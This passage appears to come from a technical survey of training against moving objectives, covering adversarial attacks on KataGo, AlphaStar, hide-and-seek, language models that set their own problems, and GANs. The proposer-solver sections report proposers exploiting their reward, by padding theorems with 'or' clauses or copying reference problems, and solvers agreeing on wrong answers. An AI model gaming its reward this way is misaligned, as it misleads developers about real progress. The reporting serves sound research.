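This is strong evidence against the idea that skill almost entirely decides games between highly skilled programs and weaker players. The sorting method of Czarnecki and colleagues would put an amateur, the attacker and KataGo on the same level if applied to just those three, because the equilibrium plays each about a third of the time. Czarnecki and colleagues could easily have missed such cases in their original evidence, because most of their programs came from general-purpose search, which is unlikely to produce a bad player that specialises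 in beating one opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues had warned that a program that seems inferior to the rest may belong to a cycle that nobody has yet observed.

The spinning top can still explain why self-play improves a program against ordinary opponents. KataGo is far from perfect play, so the top could become narrow at a level that no program has reached. High average strength does not show that a program has reached the narrow part. Ring-shaped groups seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, so its current objective gives little reward for handling them well.

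### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the repaired program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move.

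Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. In each case, they trained new attackers against the finished program:

| Defence | Positions KataGo-style program examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
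| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

They also found an attack on the December 2023 version that did not involve a ring. It won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, although more search weakened this attack more than it weakened the ring attacks.

The nine rounds resembled coevolution between a host and a parasite. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained the defender partly on games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new defender. Afterwards they played all the attackers against all the defenders, much as in a time-shift experiment. With a modest amount of search, defenders usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, and attackers usually beat earlier defenders, a pattern biologists would call escalation.

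Even so, the final defender had not learned to deal with rings in general. A separately trained attacker, which had never met the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. All these attacks used a ring, and human players easily handle the differences in its size, position and the stones inside. The repair had some effect, because this attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

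The third defence tested whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, which process small areas of the board and might therefore misjudge large groups. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and found the same weakness. They consider self-play a likely cause, since playing an opponent of equal strength that judges positions the same way does little to push a program towards unusual ones.

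*Search-contempt* (2025) proposes changing the search used in self-play so that the games fill such gaps, and suggests this might make programs harder to attack. Tseng and colleagues recommend training against a much wider range of attacks. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender, so this would require a way to find attacks with less computing power. They also suggest PSRO and other methods with more than one learner, which might discover such attacks during training and remove the weaknesses they exploit.

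## Competing populations and open-ended progress

Developers can also train many programs at once, as Tseng and colleagues suggested for finding weaknesses like KataGo's during training. "Population-based training" can mean either giving each program the same test separately or having the programs play one another. These two methods affect the current objective differently.

### Populations with a constant score

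Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the first method as a way to choose *hyperparameters*, the settings of the training process itself, such as the learning rate. It works as follows:

1. Train several copies of a model in parallel, each with different hyperparameters.
2. From time to time, score every copy on the same measure, such as the quality of its translations.
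3. Replace a weak copy with a duplicate of a stronger one.
4. Change the duplicate's hyperparameters at random and continue training.

In a simple example, the score is 1.2 − (a² + b²), which is highest when a and b are both zero. The models can't use this formula directly, so each maximizes 1.2 − (ga² + hb²) instead, where g and h are hyperparameters. Two models start at a = b = 0.9, where the score is −0.42. A model with g = 1 and h = 0 reduces a to zero but never changes b, so its score stops rising at 0.39. A model with g = 0 and h = 1 stops at the same score. If the models can copy each other and randomly change their hyperparameters, one that has already reduced a can acquire a positive h and reduce b as well.

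This resembles natural selection, but having a population doesn't by itself change the objective, because a model's score doesn't depend on what the other models do. The other models affect only whether it gets copied, just as moths with a fitness of 4 spread among moths with a fitness of 3.

Putting the members in the same game may not make the target move either, because an arms race requires scores that depend on what the other side does. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) describes a test with two factions of language models, Red and Blue, that follow written constitutions. Blue's constitution stayed fixed while Red's evolved for 30 generations, and Red's score counted only its own achievements. Red evolved to gather resources for its own projects, not to harm Blue. The correlation between the two scores was +0.09, whereas a zero-sum contest would have made it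 negative.

### Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 programs to play it in the video game Quake III Arena. The programs played with and against one another on randomly generated maps. The researchers matched players of similar skill so that each game's result was uncertain enough to learn from.

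A single result after thousands of actions gave the programs too little guidance, and programs that learned only from wins made no progress. The researchers therefore gave each program its own internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the enemy flag. There were two objectives:

inner objective = expected sum of γᵗ w(ρₜ) over a game

outer objective = probability that a program trained with rewards w wins

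Here ρₜ is the points the game awards at time t, w turns those points into the program's internal reward, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning improved each program's policy on the inner objective, while the 2017 method copied and randomly changed the internal rewards of the programs that won more often.

The scoring rule, a win for the team with more captures, never changed. The outer objective moved because the other players improved, and the inner one also moved because the internal rewards, w, changed. Early in training, the internal reward for picking up the enemy flag was large. Later it shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for enemy captures doubled. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, while defending the home base increased towards the end.

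This resembles the evolution of human tastes more closely than ordinary training does. Selection for offspring gave people a taste for sugar, much as selection for wins gave the programs an internal reward for picking up flags. Both people and programs learn from these inner rewards, which can differ from what selection favors.

The finished programs beat strong human players. A team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game, on average, than a team of two programs. Two professional game testers practised for twelve hours against a pair of programs that had stopped learning, but won only 25% of games. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as a limitation.

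### Hide-and-seek

When each side's progress creates a new problem for the other, the resulting series of challenges is an *autocurriculum*. In the best-known example, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. Hiders received 1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. The only other scoring rule was a penalty for leaving the play area. No points were given for using the boxes or ramps.

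| Approximate games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
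| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Players could ride a box because the simulation let them move themselves and the box they were holding even when they were not touching the ground.

Each time the hiders or seekers found a new strategy, the other side's objective changed. For example, locking ramps was of little use until the seekers learned to climb them. The rewards did not track this progress. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time.

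The skills carried over only partly when Baker and colleagues tested the trained programs on five new tasks in the same simulated world. On three tasks, they did slightly better than programs trained from scratch or trained to explore. They were worse at counting objects than the programs trained to explore, and they learned to build a shelter around a fixed object more slowly than those trained from scratch.

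### The AlphaStar league

In 2019 Google DeepMind used a population with specialised roles to train AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league of twelve learners that all started by imitating human games:

- Three *main agents*, one for each of the game's three races, played against themselves and against frozen copies of past players.
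- Three *main exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the main agents. If one rarely won, it could practise against older versions first.
- Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

Training regularly reset the exploiters to their starting point so that they would find new weaknesses instead of becoming good all-round players. The league thus searched for weaknesses during training, whereas the attacks on KataGo came after its developers had trained it.

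Playing all past versions equally often would have wasted many games on opponents that the learner already beat almost every time. The league therefore chose opponents according to x, the learner's share of wins against each. One rule used weights of (1 − x)ᵖ, where p is a positive number, to favour the hardest opponents. Another used x(1 − x) to favour opponents of about equal strength. With p = 1 and three possible opponents, the rules give:

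| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Chance of selection, hardest first | Chance of selection, equals first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 58% |
| 10% | 60% | 21% |

In a smaller experiment, adding past opponents to self-play greatly reduced forgetting but raised the program's Elo rating only slightly, from 1,519 to 1,540. The program's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged 46% with plain self-play and 71% with the mix.

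After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. The main exploiters became less successful during training, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses. But AlphaStar played under an anonymous account, so these games don't show how it would have done against people who could study it and practise against it.

### Digital Red Queen

Newer systems use language models to write the competing programs. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applied this to Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory. The warriors take turns executing one instruction each. They can overwrite one another's code, and the last one running wins.

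Digital Red Queen starts with one warrior. In each round, a language model repeatedly rewrites candidate warriors, and the system looks for the one that does best in a battle with all the earlier champions. The winner joins those champions for the next round. Within a round, the system keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, so that one early success does not crowd out different approaches. The search worked less well without this diversity.

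As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by humans. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human warriors, but the average program beat or tied only 27.9%. Most had specialised in a single opponent.

The researchers then ran many rounds from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 warriors written by humans. On average, the share of these that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds. Champions from separate runs also became more alike in which human-written warriors they did well against, although their code did not become more alike. This convergence was weak and visible only across many runs.

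Kumar and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among sets of three champions. They found 77% fewer when each new warrior faced the last ten champions instead of only the last one.

A growing archive also makes the objective change less and less. Suppose that a candidate's score is its average result against t past champions, F, and that each result lies between 0 and 1. If it scores s against a new champion, its average changes by

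(s − F) / (t + 1)

The change is therefore at most one half with one previous champion, one tenth with nine, and one hundredth with 99. In Digital Red Queen, all the warriors fight in one battle, so the score isn't exactly an average, but a newcomer's influence shrinks for the same reason. If the system keeps only the latest champion, the entire objective can change every round. A developer can thus control how far the objective moves by choosing how many champions to keep. Most organisms face only the rivals alive at the time, although the dormant parasites in the Belgian pond could act as a small archive if something stirred up the mud.

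### Cycling, forgetting and disengagement

Simione and Nolfi (2019) report that earlier experiments in competitive coevolution had not produced evidence of long-term general progress. The most common outcome was a cycle in which similar strategies repeatedly disappeared and returned.

*Forgetting* makes such cycles possible. Once opponents stop using a strategy, a learner gains nothing by keeping its defence against it. The learner may then lose that defence, which allows the strategy to succeed again. Forgetting can also happen without a cycle, if the old strategy never returns.

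*Disengagement* occurs when one side becomes far too strong for the other and learning stalls, as it does against a fixed chess opponent. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) illustrates this with attackers and defenders by replacing one side with opponents that act at random and never learn. Attackers beat random defenders in 14 steps on average and had little reason to learn tactics such as flanking. Defenders trained against random attackers also hardly improved. Matchmaking in Capture the Flag and the AlphaStar league served partly to protect against disengagement.

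### Measuring progress when scores are relative

Whether two competing populations are improving equally fast, cycling through the same strategies or drifting at random, each would be expected to win 50% of its contests in every generation. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to tell these cases apart, the "Current Individual against Ancestral Opponents" plot. After a run, researchers take the best individual from each generation and test it against the best opponent from every earlier generation. They show the results as a grid, with one coloured square for each pairing.

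The grid is a time-shift experiment limited to past opponents. Forgetting shows up as poor results against older opponents, and cycles show up as stripes.

Good results against ancestors still do not show that a learner can handle strangers. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) therefore distinguishes three kinds of progress:

| Kind of progress | Test opponents | What the test can miss |
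|---|---|---|
| Local | Current or recent opponents | Forgetting and cycles |
| Historical | Opponents from all earlier generations | Weakness against unfamiliar strategies |
| Global | Opponents from separate runs, as a stand-in for all possible ones | Strategies that none of the runs found |

The human-written warriors in Core War and the attackers used against KataGo serve the same purpose as opponents from separate runs. The attackers exposed a weakness that KataGo's earlier results had given little sign of.

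The same study compared four training methods for simulated predator and prey robots. Three drew opponents from archives. The fourth, Generalist, trained robots against ten opponents and then tested them against all 80 in the current population. It kept a changed robot only if the robot outperformed an existing one on this wider test, which removed changes that helped only against the training opponents. Generalist did best, but all four methods produced global progress in the long run, so the earlier cycles were not inevitable, at least in this task.

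### Do arms races keep producing new abilities?

Some researchers hope that competition can produce *open-ended* progress, meaning progress with no final level. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, requires such progress to have both continual novelty and an unbounded ability to adapt. Novelty alone is not enough, because the cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ Go strategies that Czarnecki and colleagues constructed could supply new opponents for longer than the universe has existed without any improvement in play.

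The case for open-endedness rests on systems that keep improving after those trained against a fixed test have stalled. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite programs for a capture-the-flag contest between simulated boats. Their system added each new champion to the pool of test opponents and gave more weight to the opponents that the champion did worst against. It was still improving after 400 rounds, whereas two systems with fixed opponents mostly stalled after 240 to 280. With the same language model, its programs won 61.7% of games against unfamiliar opponents, compared with 34.2% for the better of the other two. Its programs also used tactics absent from the starting programs, such as simulating the next 1.5 seconds before choosing a direction.

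The changing opponents may account for only part of that advantage. The system also tested promising programs in more games, which took extra computing time. When Li and colleagues removed one feature at a time, the score fell by 0.136 without these longer tests and by 0.071 without the new opponents. They ran each comparison only once.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage when the evaluator can improve. The system repeatedly edits the software around a language model, here GPT-6 Astra, to make it better at programming. The evaluator is a second program that reviews the code, and a better reviewer can replace it at set intervals. The resulting coder solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator, which had stopped finding better coders.

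However, this system also relies on fixed standards. The reviewer stays the same between replacements, and a new reviewer must do better than the old one on a fixed set of accepted and rejected code changes. Iacob and colleagues note that scores from different periods are comparable only when they are based on a fixed standard. Their result supports adding a moving objective to a fixed one, but it does not show what would happen without any fixed standard.

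However, the survey finds that improvement slows towards a plateau in most settings, and suggests that systems might get past it by changing their own rules of evolution. *SQL-Zero* (2026) reports that a language model trained on database problems it set itself improved at first but not in later rounds. The problems also became less varied, though the study used single runs and could not establish whether this caused the plateau.

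Baker and colleagues thought their hide-and-seek world would probably not produce more than the six stages, but suggested that more complex worlds could lead to open-ended growth. In Digital Red Queen, the champions' behaviour changed more slowly with each round, partly because the growing archive made the objective change more slowly. These plateaus depend on the size of the world and the design of the archive, so they do not rule out longer arms races in other systems.

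The experiments are good evidence that adapting opponents can take learners further than fixed ones. They don't show that progress is unlimited, and no finite experiment could. When a race levels off because the rivals have stopped changing, the current objective stays fixed too, as it did for the bacteria whose phages could no longer overcome their resistance. Training from then on is much like training on a constant loss.

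## Language models that train on problems they set themselves

Language models can give each other new challenges by writing problems instead of playing games. In *proposer-solver training*, a proposer writes problems, a solver attempts them, and reinforcement learning updates both. Developers hope this will reduce the need for human-written problems with known answers, which are expensive to produce.

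### The proposer-solver loop

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) described a version that many later systems followed. One language model both proposes and solves problems, with different instructions for each role. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it may have to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

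Let s be the share of the solver's attempts at a problem that succeed. The rewards are:

solver's reward = 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one

proposer's reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

In practice, Zhao and colleagues give −0.5 for a wrong answer and −1 for a badly formatted one. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward for the same problem falls to 0.25 once the solver succeeds in six of eight, and to zero when it succeeds every time.

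These formulas are scoring rules that stay constant throughout training. The proposer's current objective moves because s depends on the solver, and the solver's moves because the problems change. The problems that bring the proposer the most reward keep changing, while the solver is always rewarded for correct answers but needs new skills to find them. Unlike a parasite, which does best against a host with no resistance, a proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver never solves.

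Absolute Zero started from a single program that returned its input. It raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of coding and mathematics. The best earlier model of that size, which had trained on 57,000 problems selected by people, scored 48.6. In a separate comparison, training the proposer as well as the solver added only 1.4 points over training the solver alone. But even without its own training, the proposer changed as the solver learned, because both were the same model.

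### A filter that keeps the loop stable

Absolute Zero runs each program twice and discards it if the outputs differ. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this filter matters by training a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what Python programs print. The filter let programs into the pool of training problems only if they ran without errors and gave the same output twice, while anything in the right format could enter when it was off.

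They also varied the rewards. The solver either earned 1 for matching the true output or earned a reward for agreeing with itself. In the second case, it answered each problem 16 times, and each answer earned the share of the 16 that matched it. The proposer earned more when the solver failed more often, judged either by the true output or by the output that the proposer itself had claimed. The seven configurations gave these accuracies on Python programs and on a simpler language, described below:

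| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Simpler language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Self-agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
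| Off | Claimed output | Self-agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

With the filter, Python accuracy rose to about five times its starting value, even when neither reward used the true output. Without it, all four configurations ended far below where they started.

Self-agreement fails because a solver can agree with itself on a wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is 8, but the solver answers 7 in 10 of its 16 attempts and 8 in the other 6. Each 7 earns a reward of 0.625 and each 8 earns 0.375, so training makes 7 more common. Once all 16 answers are 7, they all earn the maximum reward and the solver can learn nothing more from the problem. In both unfiltered runs with this reward, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy grew to almost 1, its largest possible value, within about 200 steps. With the filter on, the gap stayed near zero, probably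 because the filter kept only problems with a definite answer that the solver could already find often enough for the majority to be right.

The solver reached false agreement faster when the proposer's reward used the true output, a result Pu and colleagues call the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They attribute it to the proposer concentrating on clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver can most easily settle on a common answer. This explanation is less secure than the main result because it rests on a comparison of two runs that both ended near zero, and Pu and colleagues write elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs. In the simpler language, the solver also ended up better when the proposer had access to true outputs, at 0.38 against 0.18.

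That language, which the model had never seen before, has 15 operations on two whole numbers, and every valid expression produces exactly one whole number. Self-agreement still reduced accuracy when the filter was off, so neither ambiguous outputs nor familiarity with Python can be the only cause. Solvers that trained on true outputs, however, stayed near their starting accuracy instead of collapsing. In Python, their proposers had filled the pool with programs whose output depended on details like the arbitrary order of items in a set, so the recorded "true" output depended partly on chance. The simpler language rules out such programs, so it excludes some of what the filter would remove.

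Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the bad programs through, with self-agreement as the solver's reward. At 5%, the gap between reward and true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test problems hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 0.65 at 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%. A developer who looked only at the test results would have had little warning of this collapse, which did not show up on a broader set of tests even at 40%. In another run, the team kept the filter strict for 150 steps before letting 5% through, and accuracy ended at 0.48, compared with 0.69 under a strict filter. Yet the same 5% had done little harm when applied from the start, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

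Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. The solver kept learning from old problems for a while, then stopped improving despite the filter.

### Loss of variety

A proposer can also end up producing only a few familiar kinds of problem that reliably earn a high reward, even though its problems still look varied. Mishra (2026) calls this *curriculum collapse* in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*.

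Much of the evidence comes from R-Zero, a system for mathematics that has no outside source of correct answers. Its proposer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers agree. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, ran it for five rounds and found that most of the loss of variety in its problems happened between the first and second rounds, though measures of repeated wording did not detect it. R-Zero already penalises similar wording within a batch, but *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that the proposer can still rephrase problems that need the same reasoning, or return to old types in later batches. The proposer can therefore cycle, much as competing programs return to strategies that their opponents can no longer beat.

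Dineen and colleagues countered this by forbidding the proposer to use a random 15% or 25% of its vocabulary, redrawn for each batch, so that it could no longer rely on fixed phrases. With 25% forbidden, an 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8, compared with 39.4 under ordinary R-Zero. A model half that size did slightly worse with 25% forbidden and slightly better with 15%.

The share of problems for which the proposer gave a correct answer fell from 56–81% in the first round to about 32–39% in the last, with or without the restriction that increased variety. When the solver's answers to a problem differ, the problem may be hard or it may make no sense, and R-Zero has no way to distinguish the two cases.

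Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline clearly in round 9. To measure how much was new in each round, they trained a small language model on the previous round's problems and answers and checked how much worse it predicted the latest ones. By round 3 the difference had fallen to zero, so the solver was still training, but on material much like what it had already seen.

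### Proposers that exploit their reward

Even a perfect check on answers does not ensure that the problems are worth solving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For each theorem that the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one. The proposer's reward was the product of two scores. The first was 1 − s, replaced by zero for problems that were impossible or among the easiest. The second came from a "guide", a copy of the original model that was not trained further, which judged whether the new theorem was relevant and clearly stated.

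Without the guide, the proposer found an easier way to make theorems difficult, which was to write long conclusions whose parts were joined by "or". Such theorems eventually made up more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the original set, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long. The solver had more problems that it could sometimes solve, and Lean confirmed that its proofs were valid, but this practice helped less with the original theorems. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually have proved 65.5% of them, compared with 67.1% with the guide. The 1.6-point difference is small, given that they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points.

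In another comparison, the proposer saw neither the unproved theorems nor the guide's scores, and its problems gave no benefit over ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. When Bailey and colleagues instead stopped the proposer from learning, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could write and ran short of useful ones. The solver still did better than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but worse than in either version where the proposer saw the unproved theorems and kept learning. The moving objective therefore helped, provided that it was tied to the original theorems.

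The solver can also stall the loop. Under one training method, it became so predictable that it solved each problem either every time or never. The proposer then received no reward and had no way to improve.

*CompassPlay* (2026) describes a more blatant exploit. Its method rewards the proposer when training on a new problem would change the solver in the same direction as training on a chosen reference problem. In one experiment the proposer could see the reference theorem and learned to copy it, often changing only the names. By round 75, 96% of the eligible problems were near-copies. The researchers suppressed the copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original. In a coding experiment, the reference was a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. Solvers trained with the CompassPlay reward scored 1.5 points higher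 on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than those trained with Absolute Zero's reward.

Despite these failures, such loops may not always level off. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) prove that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are well enough connected and the proposer moves among them in a suitably random way. The proof does not establish whether a trained proposer explores like that.

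### What has to stay fixed

In most of the successful cases, a changing curriculum stayed useful because something outside the training loop stayed fixed. Pu and colleagues relied on the behaviour of Python, and Bailey and colleagues relied on Lean, the guide and the list of theorems. Mishra sorted about 12,500 existing mathematics problems by meaning into 128 fixed groups. The proposer received a bonus for problems in groups it had recently underused, and the resulting solver beat five other methods on six of seven tests. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and likewise found that self-improvement was strongest where the checks were strongest, with formal proof checkers ranked highest and models' judgements of themselves lowest.

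The vocabulary restriction is a partial exception, since it changed with every batch and still helped, but only with variety. The proposer's answers kept getting worse.

A fixed check can also limit progress if it is itself a model with limited ability. In *J-Zero* (2026), a learned judge scores answers to problems that have no simple correct answer. When the judge stayed fixed, the solver eventually became so good that the judge could no longer tell its good answers from its bad ones, and progress stopped. When the judge trained alongside the solver, the solver kept improving. Bailey and colleagues expect that their guide, too, would have to learn before the system could solve the hardest problems. Python and Lean can check an answer however capable the solver becomes, so they do not have this weakness. The evidence therefore favours a fixed standard of correctness, but not a judge with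 fixed ability.

### Beyond code and mathematics

The same approach works for some tasks in simulated worlds. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer explores a simulated household, science laboratory or set of phone-style apps, then proposes a task and carries it out, which shows that the task is possible. The system saves the resulting state of the world, and the solver succeeds if it reaches the same state. In the world of apps, a solver trained this way completed 59.67% of test tasks, close to the 62.65% for one trained on tasks written by people.

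Essays, advice and scientific ideas leave no such state to compare. *SCOPE* (2026) replaces correct answers with lists of criteria that the model writes and applies itself. The criteria its larger models write mostly concern names, dates and amounts of money from a source text, so they too mostly test what is easy to check. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found that existing studies cluster in areas with checkable answers. They also gave AI judges 150 cases in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose correctly in 54% of cases, and in 75% with written criteria. A solver that trains against such a judge could learn to write longer or more confident answers instead of better ones.

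Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Size may matter, since in *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, smaller models usually peaked around the third round, while a larger one was still improving after five. Work inside the leading companies is harder to judge because, as Chen and colleagues note, outsiders see only what those companies publish.

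## Generative adversarial networks

The systems that write their own problems worked best when something outside the loop stayed fixed, such as the rules of Python. In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a collection of real examples, such as photographs, stays fixed. One network, the *generator*, turns random numbers into images. The other, the *discriminator*, receives real and generated images and learns to estimate the probability that each one is real. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

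### The objective

Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate for image x, and G(z) the image that the generator makes from random numbers z. Both networks train on one formula:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_data[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first term is an average over real images and the second an average over generated ones. The discriminator trains to raise V by giving real images values near 1 and generated ones values near 0. The generator trains to lower V, and it can affect only the second term. Training alternates between the two networks. Goodfellow and colleagues updated each network once per round in their experiments, starting with the discriminator.

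Early in training, the discriminator easily rejects the generator's crude images, and log(1 − D(G(z))) hardly changes when an image gets slightly better. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to increase log D(G(z)) instead, which leads to the same equilibrium. For a discriminator with the usual S-shaped output function, the new gradient is 99 times as strong when the discriminator gives an image a 1% chance of being real.

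### A fixed distance and a moving loss

For any given generator, there is a best possible discriminator. Suppose image x has probability a in the data and b among the generator's outputs. The discriminator's value for x should then maximise a log D + b log(1 − D), and setting the derivative to zero gives

D*(x) = a / (a + b)

With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 + 2 JSD, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is zero only if they are identical. A generator that always faced the best discriminator would therefore minimise a fixed measure of its distance from the data.

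Suppose that half the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, and that the generator draws both perfectly but makes 90% cats. Its distance to the data is 0.10, and would fall steadily to zero as the share of dogs rose to one half. The best discriminator gives cats a 36% chance of being real and dogs 83%. If the discriminator is then held fixed, the generator's loss is −0.44 for each cat and −1.79 for each dog, so its average loss keeps falling until it makes only dogs. The distance is then 0.22, about twice the starting value. Once the discriminator is optimal again, it gives dogs a 33% chance of being real and cats 100%, so cats now give the generator the lower loss.

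Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to that of the data if, at every step, the discriminator reaches its best state and the generator's distribution changes a little in the right direction. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the proof does not apply to real GANs, because developers adjust the parameters of neural networks rather than the distributions directly. Training a new discriminator to its best state after every step would also take far too much computation. In practice, the generator follows the slope of a loss that keeps changing as the discriminator learns.

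### Two numbers that circle each other

A game with two numbers shows what can go wrong. One player chooses x to make f(x, y) = xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. Neither can gain by moving away from x = y = 0, so this is the equilibrium. The slope is y for the first player and x for the second. If both take steps of 0.1 at the same time, the new values are

x′ = x − 0.1y

y′ = y + 0.1x

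Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = 1.01(x² + y²). The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √1.01 (about 1.005) per step, or 1.64 over 100 steps. The pair spirals outwards, completing a turn about every 63 steps. The formula xy never changes, but the first player's best direction reverses whenever y changes sign.

Smaller steps slow the growth but do not make the pair converge. With infinitely small steps, the pair moves in a circle, much as two learners do in rock-paper-scissors.

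A penalty on large values of y turns the spiral inwards. Let the second player maximise xy − ¼y², so that its slope becomes x − ½y. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the distances are:

| Steps | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 1.28 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 0.14 |

The equilibrium is still at zero. The penalty works like friction, because it pulls y back towards zero wherever x happens to be.

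### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same behaviour in a two-parameter GAN they call the Dirac-GAN. Every real example is the number 0. The generator always outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through zero with slope ψ. One version of the GAN loss makes this exactly the game xy, while the original loss makes it close to ½xy near the equilibrium.

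When the generator's parameter θ is above zero, the discriminator's slope grows and pushes θ down. The slope is steepest when θ reaches zero, so θ overshoots, and the same then happens in reverse below zero. Even if the generator starts out perfect, nothing flattens the discriminator's slope. Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous steps of any size lead away from the equilibrium. When the networks took turns, they settled into a stable cycle around it.

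They then added a penalty of (γ/2)ψ². Near the equilibrium, two numbers (the eigenvalues of the system) determine the motion:

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − c²)

Here c is 1 for the game xy and ½ for the original GAN loss. For any positive γ, the real parts are negative, so training converges if the steps are small enough. When γ is less than 2c, the expression under the root is negative and the path spirals inwards. The rotation disappears once γ reaches 2c. The penalty in the table above corresponds to γ = ½ and c = 1, so the pair still circled.

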